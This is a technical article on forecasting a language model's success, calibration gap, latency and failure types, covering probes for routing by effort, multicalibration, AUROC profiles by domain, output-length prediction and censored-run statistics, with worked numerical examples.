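Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the activations still contain the information at high effort, but in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. Their evidence is a small neural network that averaged an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This average also depends on the two AIME failures, which the network happened to rank better. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

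On AMC, probes predicted how hard people find a problem almost equally well at every setting, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.84. For the model's own success rate, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40. As the model learns to solve problems that people find hard, human difficulty predicts its failures less well, and some probes appear to track the problem's difficulty for people more than the model's chance of solving it.

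#### What the probes save

The researchers used the probes to choose among five options for each question: GPT-OSS-20B at its three settings and two smaller models. The system picks the option with the highest value of

forecast − λ × average cost

where costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. These are results for the 5,000 MATH questions, with the cost of the whole set:

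| Option | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| Medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| High effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Choice by probe, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Choice by probe, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Choice by probe, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7% | $6.37 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that using probes to choose the effort level saves about 70% compared with using high effort on every question. Few developers would pay for high effort on every question, because medium effort is almost as accurate and costs less than a third as much. Compared with medium effort, choosing by probe at λ = 0.2 saves 12% and is 0.3 points more accurate.

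At a cost of $10.35, the probes get 1.2 points more right than a random mixture of low and medium effort, which would get about 90.5%. With no penalty for cost, they also beat each option used alone by at least a point. These figures are somewhat favourable because they come from trying many values of λ on the test questions, whereas a deployed system has to fix λ beforehand.

On AIME 2025, choosing by probe produced 28 correct answers, the same as high effort, for about a third less money. At roughly the cost of medium effort, it did no better than medium effort alone. On GSM8K, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every question gave 94.5% accuracy for $0.43, and choosing by probe cost slightly more for the same accuracy.

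## Forecasting where the model's stated confidence is wrong

A forecast of success is enough to choose a strategy, but many systems also show users the model's stated confidence or compare it with a threshold. Their developers need to know on which tasks that number is too high or too low, and by how much. The self-model's second output provides this as the calibration gap g, mean confidence minus accuracy.

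### Why the gap belongs to a group

Calibration error can only be measured by averaging over many answers. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in each answer. Confidence minus outcome is −0.20 when an answer is right and +0.80 when it is wrong. A perfectly calibrated model gets four out of five such answers right, so these differences average zero. A positive average would mean that 80% was too high.

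*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) states that nobody can measure the probability of an individual outcome from data, only the average outcome in a large enough reference class (a set of similar cases). Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviews many attempts to define the risk of a single case and concludes that the concept remains elusive. Someone therefore has to choose the reference class. The question about ending the supplier's contract early belongs to law, to clause interpretation and to questions about long documents, and the gap may differ in each. The g that a self-model gives for a question therefore depends on which group the developer has put that question in.

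### Forecasting the gap of a cell

The standard error of a gap observed in n answers is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of confidence minus outcome. Suppose a cell has 50 answers, the model stated 92% confidence in each, and 38 were right. Accuracy is 76%, so the gap is +16 percentage points with a standard error of 6, and the 95% interval runs from +4 to +28. The model is overconfident here, but subtracting 16 points from its confidence could correct far too much or too little.

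Shrinkage helps, as it does with success rates. If the average gap over all cells is +6 points and true gaps vary between cells with a standard deviation τ, the cell's own data get a weight of

τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

With τ at 6 points, the weight is about one half and the forecast for the cell's true gap is +11 points, with an interval from +3 to +19. The interval for the gap observed in the next 50 answers is wider, from about −4 to +25 points, because chance also affects those outcomes.

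These formulas assume independent answers. When a log contains several attempts at the same task, a developer can instead follow Suvarna and colleagues, who drew whole tasks at random with replacement 1,000 times, recalculated the gap each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

The same model can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions of four types and state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on questions about the exact wording of well-known texts. It was slightly underconfident on questions it had no way to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Each type has only 50 questions, so the margin of error on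 the gap between confidence and accuracy can reach 14 points, and the slight underconfidence may be due to chance. The researchers ran every question three times, but this does little to reduce the margin of error.

### Why expected calibration error is inflated in small cells

Chance errors cancel in the signed gap, but they add up in ECE because it takes absolute differences. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% for every answer. In a bin of 10 answers, its success rate will differ from 80% by 10 percentage points on average. The average difference is 3 points with 100 answers and 1 point with 1,000. A developer who ranks cells by ECE will therefore tend to find the smallest cells worst calibrated, even if the model is equally well calibrated in all of them. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the excess. Roelofs, Cain and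 colleagues found in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) that bins with equal numbers of answers inflate ECE less than bins of equal width.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing subsets of one model's answers to a gender-bias test. Mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 answers and 0.240 with 500. The inflation is modest because this model is badly calibrated, and chance seldom reverses the sign of a large gap between confidence and accuracy. In a well-calibrated cell of 50 answers, most of the measured ECE may be noise.

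### Multicalibration

The overall gap between confidence and accuracy can be near zero even when a model makes large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems. Its confidence could still be perfectly calibrated across both kinds of question together.

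Multicalibration rules this out for any groups the developer names. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it to protect groups of people from discriminatory predictions, for example about loan repayment. The requirement is that, for every group G and every forecast value v,

success rate among answers in G with forecast v = v

The groups may overlap, so a question can count as both "law" and "long document". The standard procedure corrects an existing set of forecasts:

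1. Choose the groups and round the forecasts to a grid, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. For every pair of group and forecast level, calculate the gap and multiply its square by the pair's share of all answers.
3. Take the pair with the largest result and replace its forecasts with its observed success rate.
4. Recalculate everything and repeat until the remaining errors are below a chosen tolerance.

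Here is one correction worked by hand, for an invented log of 1,000 answers. The table shows three groups at the forecast level 0.9:

| Group | Answers at 0.9 | Right | Success rate | Gap | Share × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.0020 |
| Long documents | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.0090 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.0032 |

Mathematics has the largest gap, but long documents have the largest weighted error because there are five times as many of them. The procedure therefore lowers the forecast for the 100 long-document answers from 0.9 to 0.6. This reduces their mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.24 and the Brier score of the whole log by 0.009, the figure in the last column.

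Suppose 80 of the 100 long documents are legal and 50 of those answers are right. The other 120 legal answers still have a forecast of 0.9, and 110 of them are right, a success rate of 0.92. The gap for law at this level has almost disappeared without any correction to law itself. Correcting each group separately from the original table would also have lowered the forecasts for short legal documents, even though those forecasts were accurate. After recalculation, mathematics is corrected next.

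#### The danger of small groups

Each correction relies on a success rate that may come from only a few answers. This hurt the results when Detommaso and colleagues applied the procedure to P(True) scores from four language models, all now old. On MMLU, the average Brier score was 0.305 before correction. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups, lowered it to 0.230, while basic multicalibration lowered it only to 0.252.

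They then changed the procedure to pool neighbouring forecast levels, stop before correcting very small sets, and stop when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves. This version reached a Brier score of 0.225. A much simpler method, logistic regression with one adjustment per group, reached 0.224. Most of the improvement over the raw scores therefore came from recalibration in general, and the groups added little.

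*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites a similar finding that, on some other benchmarks, ordinary calibration produced better calibration within groups than reserving part of the data for a separate multicalibration step. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving multicalibration error takes about eight times as much data if the number of groups may grow as the error tolerance shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, it takes about four times as much, the same as for ordinary calibration.

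#### Finding the groups from the data

The developer may not know where the errors are. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) trains a network to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, and estimates the gap at any point by averaging over its neighbours. The training penalises points with too few neighbours, because if the network isolated every training example, each average would be a single outcome. When the input is only a question, this estimate can supply g before the model answers.

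The experiments covered 12 language models on four datasets, for 48 combinations. In 18 of them, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than overall, and that region contained 41% of the test examples on average. Correcting confidence by region reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions. Methods that used only the confidence score improved calibration overall but were less reliable within regions, and often made well-calibrated regions worse. The experiments used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a deployed assistant.

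### Groups based on the reasoning trace

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) adds groups that describe how the model reasoned. Qwen3-8B reasoned about and answered questions from four benchmarks. In a separate call, it judged each answer without seeing the reasoning, and P(True) from that call was the initial forecast. The paper grouped questions by topic using their embeddings, which gave 39 topic groups for MMLU.

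For the reasoning groups, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, read only the reasoning trace and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, seriously considers at least two answers, retracts an earlier claim, or checks a key step by another method. The groups overlap, and some are large. Of 14,609 traces, 7,723 expressed uncertainty and 6,566 seriously considered at least two answers.

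Computer-security questions in MMLU show what topic groups miss. Fedorova and colleagues took the answers to which a predictor already multicalibrated by topic gave a forecast between 70% and 80%:

| Answers | Mean forecast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning weighed several answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| The rest | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The forecast looks accurate for the topic, but it is 26 points too high for one set of answers and 14 points too low for the other. The second set has 53 answers, and the percentages imply about 34 in the first. The 41-point difference between the two sets is too large to be ordinary sampling error, but this example is one of many possible combinations of topic, forecast level and trace question, so a difference this size is probably not typical.

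The results for whole benchmarks are firmer. The table gives Brier scores on questions held out from fitting. The first row is the score of a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy.

| Forecast | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| P(True), uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Recalibrated without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
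| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding reasoning groups to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

Uncorrected P(True) is worse than the constant on all four benchmarks. Even after recalibration, it is barely better than the constant on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so it contains little usable information there about which answers are right. Part of the gain from the reasoning groups may therefore come simply from giving a weak predictor access to the trace. Xiao and colleagues' correctness model has that access directly, because its input is the full response. Fedorova and colleagues prefer groups because the grouping procedure can keep forecasts calibrated by topic and works with any initial score.

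Reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both kinds together on three benchmarks. Topics mattered more on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, where the model answered only 21% correctly. The worst topic there had a squared calibration error of 0.192 with reasoning groups alone and 0.096 with both. On MMLU, the average error by topic was between 0.008 and 0.010 for every grouping. These differences mean little because, by a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would score about 0.005 to 0.007 with so few answers per topic.

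#### Costs and limits

The improvement depends on which model labels the traces. On MMLU, labels from the small Qwen3-4B lowered the Brier score only from 0.127 to 0.124, while Gemma's labels lowered it to 0.112. Gemma, the larger model, may describe the traces more accurately, or its own knowledge of the subject may influence its labels. Another method needs no labelling model and takes much less compute. It groups traces by their length and by how often words such as "perhaps" and "however" appear. Combined with topics, it reached a score of 0.118.

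Reasoning groups also transferred to other benchmarks better than topic groups did. A predictor fitted on TriviaQA and applied to MMLU scored 0.128 with reasoning groups and 0.185 with topic groups. But a predictor fitted on PopQA scored 0.240 on MMLU with reasoning groups, worse than the uncorrected score. On a separate task, forecasting whether a response is unsafe, the original ten questions barely improved on topics (0.106 against 0.107). Adding five questions about safety reasoning lowered the score to 0.102, but the error in the worst topic rose.

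Adding groups does not always improve the forecasts. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common kinds of answer, whose true success rates are 1, 0 and 0.6 and whose forecasts are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group containing the first two kinds, the procedure corrects both and ends with forecasts of 1, 0 and 0.2. Suppose the developer adds a group containing all three kinds and starts again from the original forecasts. The largest weighted error is then in the new group, among the answers forecast at 0.2, which have an average success rate of 0.8. The procedure raises the forecasts for these answers, the first and third kinds, to 0.8. All three kinds now have the same forecast, and with the loose tolerance in this example, the procedure stops.

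The reasoning groups exist only after the model has reasoned, so they can improve only a post-answer forecast. A pre-answer forecast of the gap has to rely on the topic and other features of the question.

### Forecasting how informative the confidence is

Subtracting the gap improves calibration but not discrimination, and the two can vary in opposite directions. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3 4B was better calibrated on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.069 against 0.255 on TriviaQA, but it discriminated better on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.773. A self-model could therefore also forecast the AUROC of the raw confidence in each domain, so that the system uses a confidence threshold only where the confidence is informative.

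Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested whether such differences exist. The study asked 33 models 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 in each of six groups of subjects, and requested an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. The corrected second version of the paper gives these averages:

| Subjects | Mean AUROC | Best domain for | Worst domain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
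| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Applied subjects ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, they were significantly ahead of every domain except factual recall, and no other difference between domains was significant. Applied subjects also had the lowest accuracy of the six domains, at 83%, so easier questions do not explain their lead. Two subjects in the same domain were no more alike in AUROC across models than two subjects in different domains, so the domains are only a convenient grouping.

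#### Why the profile of a single model is unreliable

Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's six AUROCs in one half with those in the other. The median correlation was 0.16, where 1 would mean the halves agreed perfectly on the model's strong and weak domains. Overall AUROC was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models.

The AUROC estimates for individual domains are imprecise because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, and there were few wrong ones. The median combination of model and domain had only 20 wrong answers, and its 95% interval was about 0.20 wide. GLM-5's AUROC of 0.818 in humanities, apparently its best domain, is based on only three wrong answers.

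Even a narrow interval can be misleading when it is based on few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.485 in natural science, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.50, but it made only seven errors. Cacioli computed the intervals by resampling the recorded answers. If all seven errors had the highest confidence, as these figures suggest, then so would every error in every resample. One more error with low confidence could push the AUROC above the interval.

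#### A profile created by the parser

Because of an extraction error, the first version of the Atlas reported that GPT-oss-120B had unusually variable confidence and an AUROC of 0.530, and treated this as a distinct kind of failure. The extraction software had inserted 50 whenever it found no confidence in a response, which happened in 980 of 1,500 cases. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC is 0.800. These responses are not a random sample, because missing values were more common in some domains than in others, so the model's profile by domain still can't be interpreted.

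ffrench-Constant and colleagues fill in missing values on purpose. They score an unreadable response or a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving it out would flatter models that refuse hard questions. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a self-model that learns from such values learns the behaviour of the parser. A log should record a missing confidence as missing.

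#### Fitting a profile to one model

A rough calculation from the Atlas's interval widths suggests that a developer needs about 80 errors in each of two domains to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUROC difference of 0.10 between them. That is about the average difference between applied subjects and formal reasoning. At an error rate of 8%, collecting 80 errors takes about 1,000 graded questions per domain. Estimating the calibration gap takes far fewer questions. With 250 questions and the same error rate, its margin of error is about 3 points either way, while the AUROC is uncertain by about 0.10.

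With a log of ordinary size, a developer can therefore reasonably estimate a separate gap for each well-filled cell but use the model's overall AUROC as the starting estimate in every domain. The developer could adjust that estimate by the average difference found across many models, about +0.06 for applied subjects and −0.04 for formal reasoning, and revise it from the model's own record only as errors accumulate. Those differences come from MMLU and one prompt, so they are a starting guess for other tasks.

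The profile also applies only to the kind of confidence and the model version that produced it. Cacioli had results for 20 of the models from another test, in which the model chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. AUROC on that test did not correlate with AUROC for stated percentages on MMLU.

A new version can change the profile in different ways. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, overall AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.80, and when the newer model repeated the older one's confident errors, it was about 8 points less confident. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, overall AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got confidently wrong. On questions that only the newer Gemma got wrong, its mean confidence was 91%, so a confidence threshold would let most of those errors through despite the higher AUROC.

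## Forecasting latency and kinds of failure

If the model usually takes four minutes to prove the inequality, a 72% chance of success is little help to a user who needs the proof within one minute. The self-model's two remaining outputs, latency t and kind of failure φ, cover this case. They overlap because a run that misses its deadline has also failed.

### Where the time goes

Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, divide latency into three parts:

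latency = waiting in the queue + reading the prompt + generating the output

A request waits until the server has enough free memory and computing capacity. The model then processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces its first output token. It generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each with a full pass through the model.

In the opening example, the direct answer about the contract took four seconds. That might include 0.5 seconds of waiting, 1 second of reading and 2.5 seconds to generate 125 tokens at 50 tokens a second. Long reasoning took 70 seconds because the model generated about 3,400 tokens, which raised the share of time spent on generation from about 60% to 98%. Real models can differ by just as much. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens per answer and its reasoning version averaged 6,066. At 50 tokens a second, those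 answers would take about 8 seconds and two minutes to generate.

The server can count the prompt's tokens as soon as the request arrives, but it has to forecast the output's length. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found that very long prompts were generally rare, while very long outputs were common in some workloads.

### Why a single number is not enough

Output length varies widely even for the same prompt, because the model samples its tokens at random. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) examines 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. On average, the 90th percentile of a prompt's response lengths was 4.6 times the median, and the 99th percentile was 10.8 times the median. The paper attributes this to differences in how readily responses end. Some have almost no chance of ending for long stretches, for example while the model is in the middle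 of a data structure it has to complete.

Suppose a self-model forecasts a median of 2,000 tokens and a 90th percentile of 6,000 for a short proof. At 50 tokens a second, that is 40 and 120 seconds. If the deadline is 60 seconds, or 3,000 tokens, the median is within it, but between 10% and 50% of runs will be late. The exact share depends on the shape of the distribution. If the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve, 32% of runs will be late, even though the mean of 58 seconds is also within the deadline. Waiting and reading the prompt also take time, and if they take 10 seconds, the share of late runs rises to 40%.

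To learn a quantile such as the 90th percentile, a predictor needs a loss that treats underestimates and overestimates differently. The usual choice is the quantile loss, or pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a forecast q and an actual length y, it is

loss = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, a forecast 1,000 tokens too low has a loss of 900, and one 1,000 tokens too high has a loss of 100. Raising q by one token adds 1 − τ to the loss for each run shorter than q and subtracts τ for each longer run. The average loss therefore changes by P(y < q) − τ, which is zero when a fraction τ of runs are shorter than q. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so a predictor trained on absolute error learns the median, while one trained on squared error learns the mean.

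A forecast 90th percentile is calibrated if 90% of actual lengths fall below it. *MAPS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to each length forecast to reach a target like this. The method records how many tokens too low each recent forecast was, counting overestimates as zero. With 99 recent requests, the margin for 90% coverage is the 90th-smallest of these shortfalls. If that shortfall is 700 tokens, a forecast of 2,000 becomes an upper limit of 2,700.

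The method guarantees 90% coverage if new requests resemble the recent ones. The guarantee applies to all requests together, so requests for long proofs could still exceed their limits more than 10% of the time. The method also learns only from completed requests, which can leave out the runs that exceed their forecasts the most.

### Predicting length before generation

Several recent predictors reuse the target model's internal activations, or hidden states, and so add little computation. They differ in which states they use and how they are trained:

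- Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations*, average the states of all the prompt's tokens. They give more weight to tokens where the model is less certain what comes next. A small network turns this average into probabilities for 20 ranges of length.
- Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, use only the last prompt token's state. They train on several sampled lengths per prompt instead of one, so that the predictor learns the distribution.
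- Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, use a linear probe on the last prompt token's state.
- Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OUTLETS*, take states from a draft model, a small network that many servers use to propose several tokens ahead for the large model to check. Because developers train the draft model to look ahead, its states may contain more information about when a response will end.

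The table gives each method's mean absolute error in tokens. TRAIL is an earlier method that feeds hidden states to a small classifier.

| Method | Target model and data | Error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B on long texts, reasoning and training samples | 103 | 138 for TRAIL |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics, code, long texts and chat | 57 | 64 for TRAIL |
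| Merzouk and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | 42 | 59 for always predicting the median |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B on chat | 187 | 211 for a small network on the target model's own states |

The rows are not comparable because typical lengths differ. The chat responses in the last row averaged 1,054 tokens, so an error of 187 is about 18% of the length, or 4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When asked to state the length of its response in advance, the same model had an error of 936 tokens, almost as large as the average response.

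The evidence for weighting by uncertainty is mixed. Across the models Xie and colleagues tested, it lowered the average error by 29% compared with the best earlier method. On reasoning tasks, however, TRAIL was more accurate for the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. When Wang and colleagues ran the uncertainty-weighted method on their own data, its average error for Qwen2.5 7B was 113 tokens, compared with 64 for TRAIL. On chat prompts, the uncertainty-weighted method did slightly worse than always predicting the median.

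Part of the error is unavoidable because length varies randomly between runs of the same prompt. Wang and colleagues measure error against each prompt's median length, but a single run differs from that median by 43 tokens on average. Merzouk and colleagues estimate this random variation at about 35 tokens for Llama on GSM8K, so their probe's error of 42 tokens leaves little room for improvement.

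These results are also a poor guide to long reasoning, because two of the studies excluded long outputs. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every response that reached 1,024 tokens, which removed up to 37.5% of responses on a set of reasoning problems. Wen and colleagues excluded responses longer than 2,048 tokens. Either rule would have excluded many responses from Phi-4's reasoning version, which average 6,066 tokens.

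### Updating the forecast during generation

Elapsed time alone can improve a forecast. In the example with the 60-second deadline, a run still going after 40 seconds has a 64% chance of being late, up from 32% at the start.

Hidden states during generation can sometimes improve a forecast of response length. Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the number of remaining tokens from the hidden state at each position. They compared it with a countdown, which starts from the forecast made before generation and subtracts one for each token generated. The probe's error was lower by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe's error was 37 tokens, compared with 44 for the countdown. On a set of harder reasoning problems, however, the probe was slightly worse than the countdown for two of the three models.

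The probe's forecast can rise, unlike a countdown. Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times in its GSM8K solutions, and the forecast rose by 73 tokens on average at that word. At comparable positions without it, the forecast fell by 0.7. The model's state may reflect the extra work ahead, or the probe may have learned to add tokens whenever "Wait" appears. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The forecast can also remain far too low after rising, as in one example where it went from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

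Wen and colleagues also report smaller errors during generation than before it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on chat, the error falls from 187 tokens to 117. But errors tend to shrink anyway as the response proceeds, because fewer tokens remain. Their main results don't include a countdown for comparison.

### Combining length with server load

Waiting time and speed depend on the server's current load, so it makes sense for the self-model to forecast the number of tokens and for the router to convert that number into seconds.

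A simple conversion adds the waiting time to the predicted length multiplied by the time per token. Patel and colleagues describe a router called SCORE that works this way. Yoshimura, van de Beek and Chiba (2026), in *Accuracy Is Speed*, use a similar formula:

latency = seconds per token × (tokens for this request + 0.7 × tokens queued or in progress)

Their router divides this latency by the model's probability of success and picks the model with the lowest result. A model that takes 20 seconds and succeeds 40% of the time scores 50 seconds, while one that takes 30 seconds and succeeds 75% of the time scores 40. The score equals the expected time to a correct answer if every retry has the same independent chance of success. This condition often fails, because a model with random sampling switched off repeats its mistakes. The router therefore penalises models that have already failed on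 the request.

Such formulas simplify how servers work. A server processes many requests at once, so a new prompt competes with responses already under way. Patel and colleagues tested a formula that estimates the time to the first token by dividing the number of pending prompt tokens by the server's reading speed, and it was off by 85% on average. Their own estimator predicts the remaining length of every current response, then simulates the server's schedule until the new request gets its first token. Its average error was about 5%, and each estimate took 0.1 milliseconds. A reasoning model's first token is only the start of its reasoning, so a user who wants the final answer still needs a forecast of the output length.

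Length forecasts can also reduce waiting. Wen and colleagues used theirs to balance work across an overloaded system and serve short requests first. This cut 99th-percentile latency for requests under 800 tokens from 59.8 to 39.0 seconds.

### Defining the kinds of failure

Each attempt can end in only one way, so the outcomes compete, and their probabilities add up to one. This table uses five outcomes and gives an invented forecast for the proof with long reasoning, assuming a limit of five minutes:

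| Outcome | How to label it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in time | Grade the answer and check the finishing time | 0.72 |
| Wrong answer | Grade the answer | 0.08 |
| No answer or refusal | Have a person or a classifier read the response | 0.02 |
| Tool or format error | Check the output against the required format | 0.03 |
| Timeout | Compare the time or token count with the limit | 0.15 |

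The first row is the self-model's p. Dividing the other four rows by 0.28, the total probability of failure, gives φ. If the attempt fails, there is a 54% probability that the cause is a timeout.

The labelling rules have to settle cases that fit two categories. For example, if an agent repeats a faulty tool call until its time runs out, the failure could be labelled a tool error, after its cause, or a timeout, after how the run ended. The cause is more useful for choosing a remedy but harder to identify, so two people should label a sample independently to test whether the rules are clear.

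A timeout can have several causes. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), only 31 of 45,000 responses from three models reached the 65,536-token limit, and 25 of those ended in an exactly repeating loop. Extra time would probably not have helped those 25, so it makes sense to label loops separately from slow but productive reasoning.

The log should also record when late answers finish, because a correct proof that arrives after 70 seconds is a timeout under a 60-second deadline but a success under a 90-second one.

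### Scoring a forecast with several outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the log loss is −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score of one attempt adds up the squared errors for all outcomes:

Brier score = Σ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Here yₖ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. With two outcomes, this Brier score is twice the one defined earlier. If the proof succeeds, the forecast in the table has a log loss of 0.33 and a Brier score of 0.11. If the proof times out, the log loss is 1.90 and the Brier score is 1.25.

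Rare outcomes have little effect on the average Brier score. If tool errors occur in 1% of attempts, always forecasting 1% gives a mean squared error of 0.0099 for that outcome, so a perfect forecast could lower that error by only 0.0099. A developer should therefore also measure AUROC for each kind of failure against all other outcomes, and report the number of cases. A log of 300 attempts would contain only about three tool errors, too few for a useful AUROC. A failure that never occurred in 300 attempts could still have a true rate of 1%.

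Log loss, by contrast, is infinite if an outcome occurs to which the forecast gave zero probability. Shrinkage, as used for success rates, prevents this:

share of failures of kind k = (nₖ + w × mₖ) / (n + w)

Here n is the number of failures in the cell, nₖ is the number of kind k, mₖ is that kind's share of failures across all cells, and w is the weight of the prior. For example, if a cell has 20 failures and none are refusals, but refusals make up 5% of failures across all cells, then with w = 10 the estimated share of refusals in that cell is 0.5 / 30, or 1.7%.

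Developers sometimes give rare outcomes extra weight during training so that the predictor does not ignore them. This makes the forecast probabilities of those outcomes too high, and the developer then has to correct them. With a tenfold weight, an outcome with a true rate of 1% gets a forecast of about 9%.

### Why runs cut off by a limit must stay in the data

When a system stops a run at a limit, the log shows only that the full run would have taken longer. Statisticians call such a record right-censored. Dropping these records makes the model look faster, and usually more accurate, than it is. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model answered GSM8K questions with a limit of 512 tokens. It was right in 99.0% of the runs that finished, but software could extract a correct answer from only 31.8% of the runs that were cut off. A self-model trained only on the finished runs would forecast near-certain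 success.

Counting every cut-off run as a failure is right for the limit that applied, but wrong for a longer one. Take an invented log of 200 similar runs, half with a limit of 60 seconds and half with a limit of 120. After 60 seconds, 60 runs were unfinished. The system stopped 30 of them and let the other 30 continue:

| | First 60 seconds | Next 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at the start | 200 | 30 |
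| Correct | 126 | 12 |
| Wrong | 14 | 9 |
| Unfinished at the end | 60 | 9 |

To forecast success within 120 seconds, a developer could drop all unfinished runs, which gives 138 right out of 161, or 86%. Counting them as failures gives 138 out of 200, or 69%. The better method uses each run for as long as the system observed it:

126/200 + (60/200) × (12/30) = 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75

The same calculation gives a 16% chance of a wrong answer and a 9% chance of no answer within 120 seconds. It assumes that the system did not set the time limits according to difficulty. If the system gave harder questions more time, the 30 runs that continued would not reliably show how the 30 it stopped would have ended.

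Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply this idea to individual questions. On one competition problem, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one run and a wrong answer after 3,032 in another, and had not finished a third at the limit of 4,096. Their method, CRATER, estimates two hazards. The hazard h₁(t) is the rate at which runs still going after t tokens finish with a right answer, and h₂(t) is the rate for wrong answers. The probability that a run is still going after t tokens is

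S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

and the probability of a right answer within a budget of B tokens is

P(right by B) = ∫₀ᴮ h₁(t) S(t) dt

In training, a run that finishes at t with outcome k contributes hₖ(t)S(t) to the likelihood. A run cut off at C contributes S(C), so it counts as evidence of a long response but not as a right or wrong answer. The forecaster's inputs are an embedding of the question and the language model's configuration, so the forecast is available before generation. A single fitted forecaster covers every budget up to the limit in the data, but the data contain no evidence about outcomes beyond that limit.

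Jiang and colleagues used the forecasts to choose a model and token budget for problems from MATH. At hypothetical prices, this cost 53% less than a strong reference method and got 96.4% of answers right, compared with 97.3% for the reference method.

### Failure profiles from past tool calls

CRATER separates wrong answers from unfinished ones, but many remedies need finer categories. In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) build failure profiles from past tool calls. They compare each failed call with the correct one and record five kinds of error: a wrong function name, a missing argument, an argument of the wrong type, a broken constraint and a wrong argument value. One call can contain several of these errors, so a forecaster would need a separate probability for each, and these need not add up to one.

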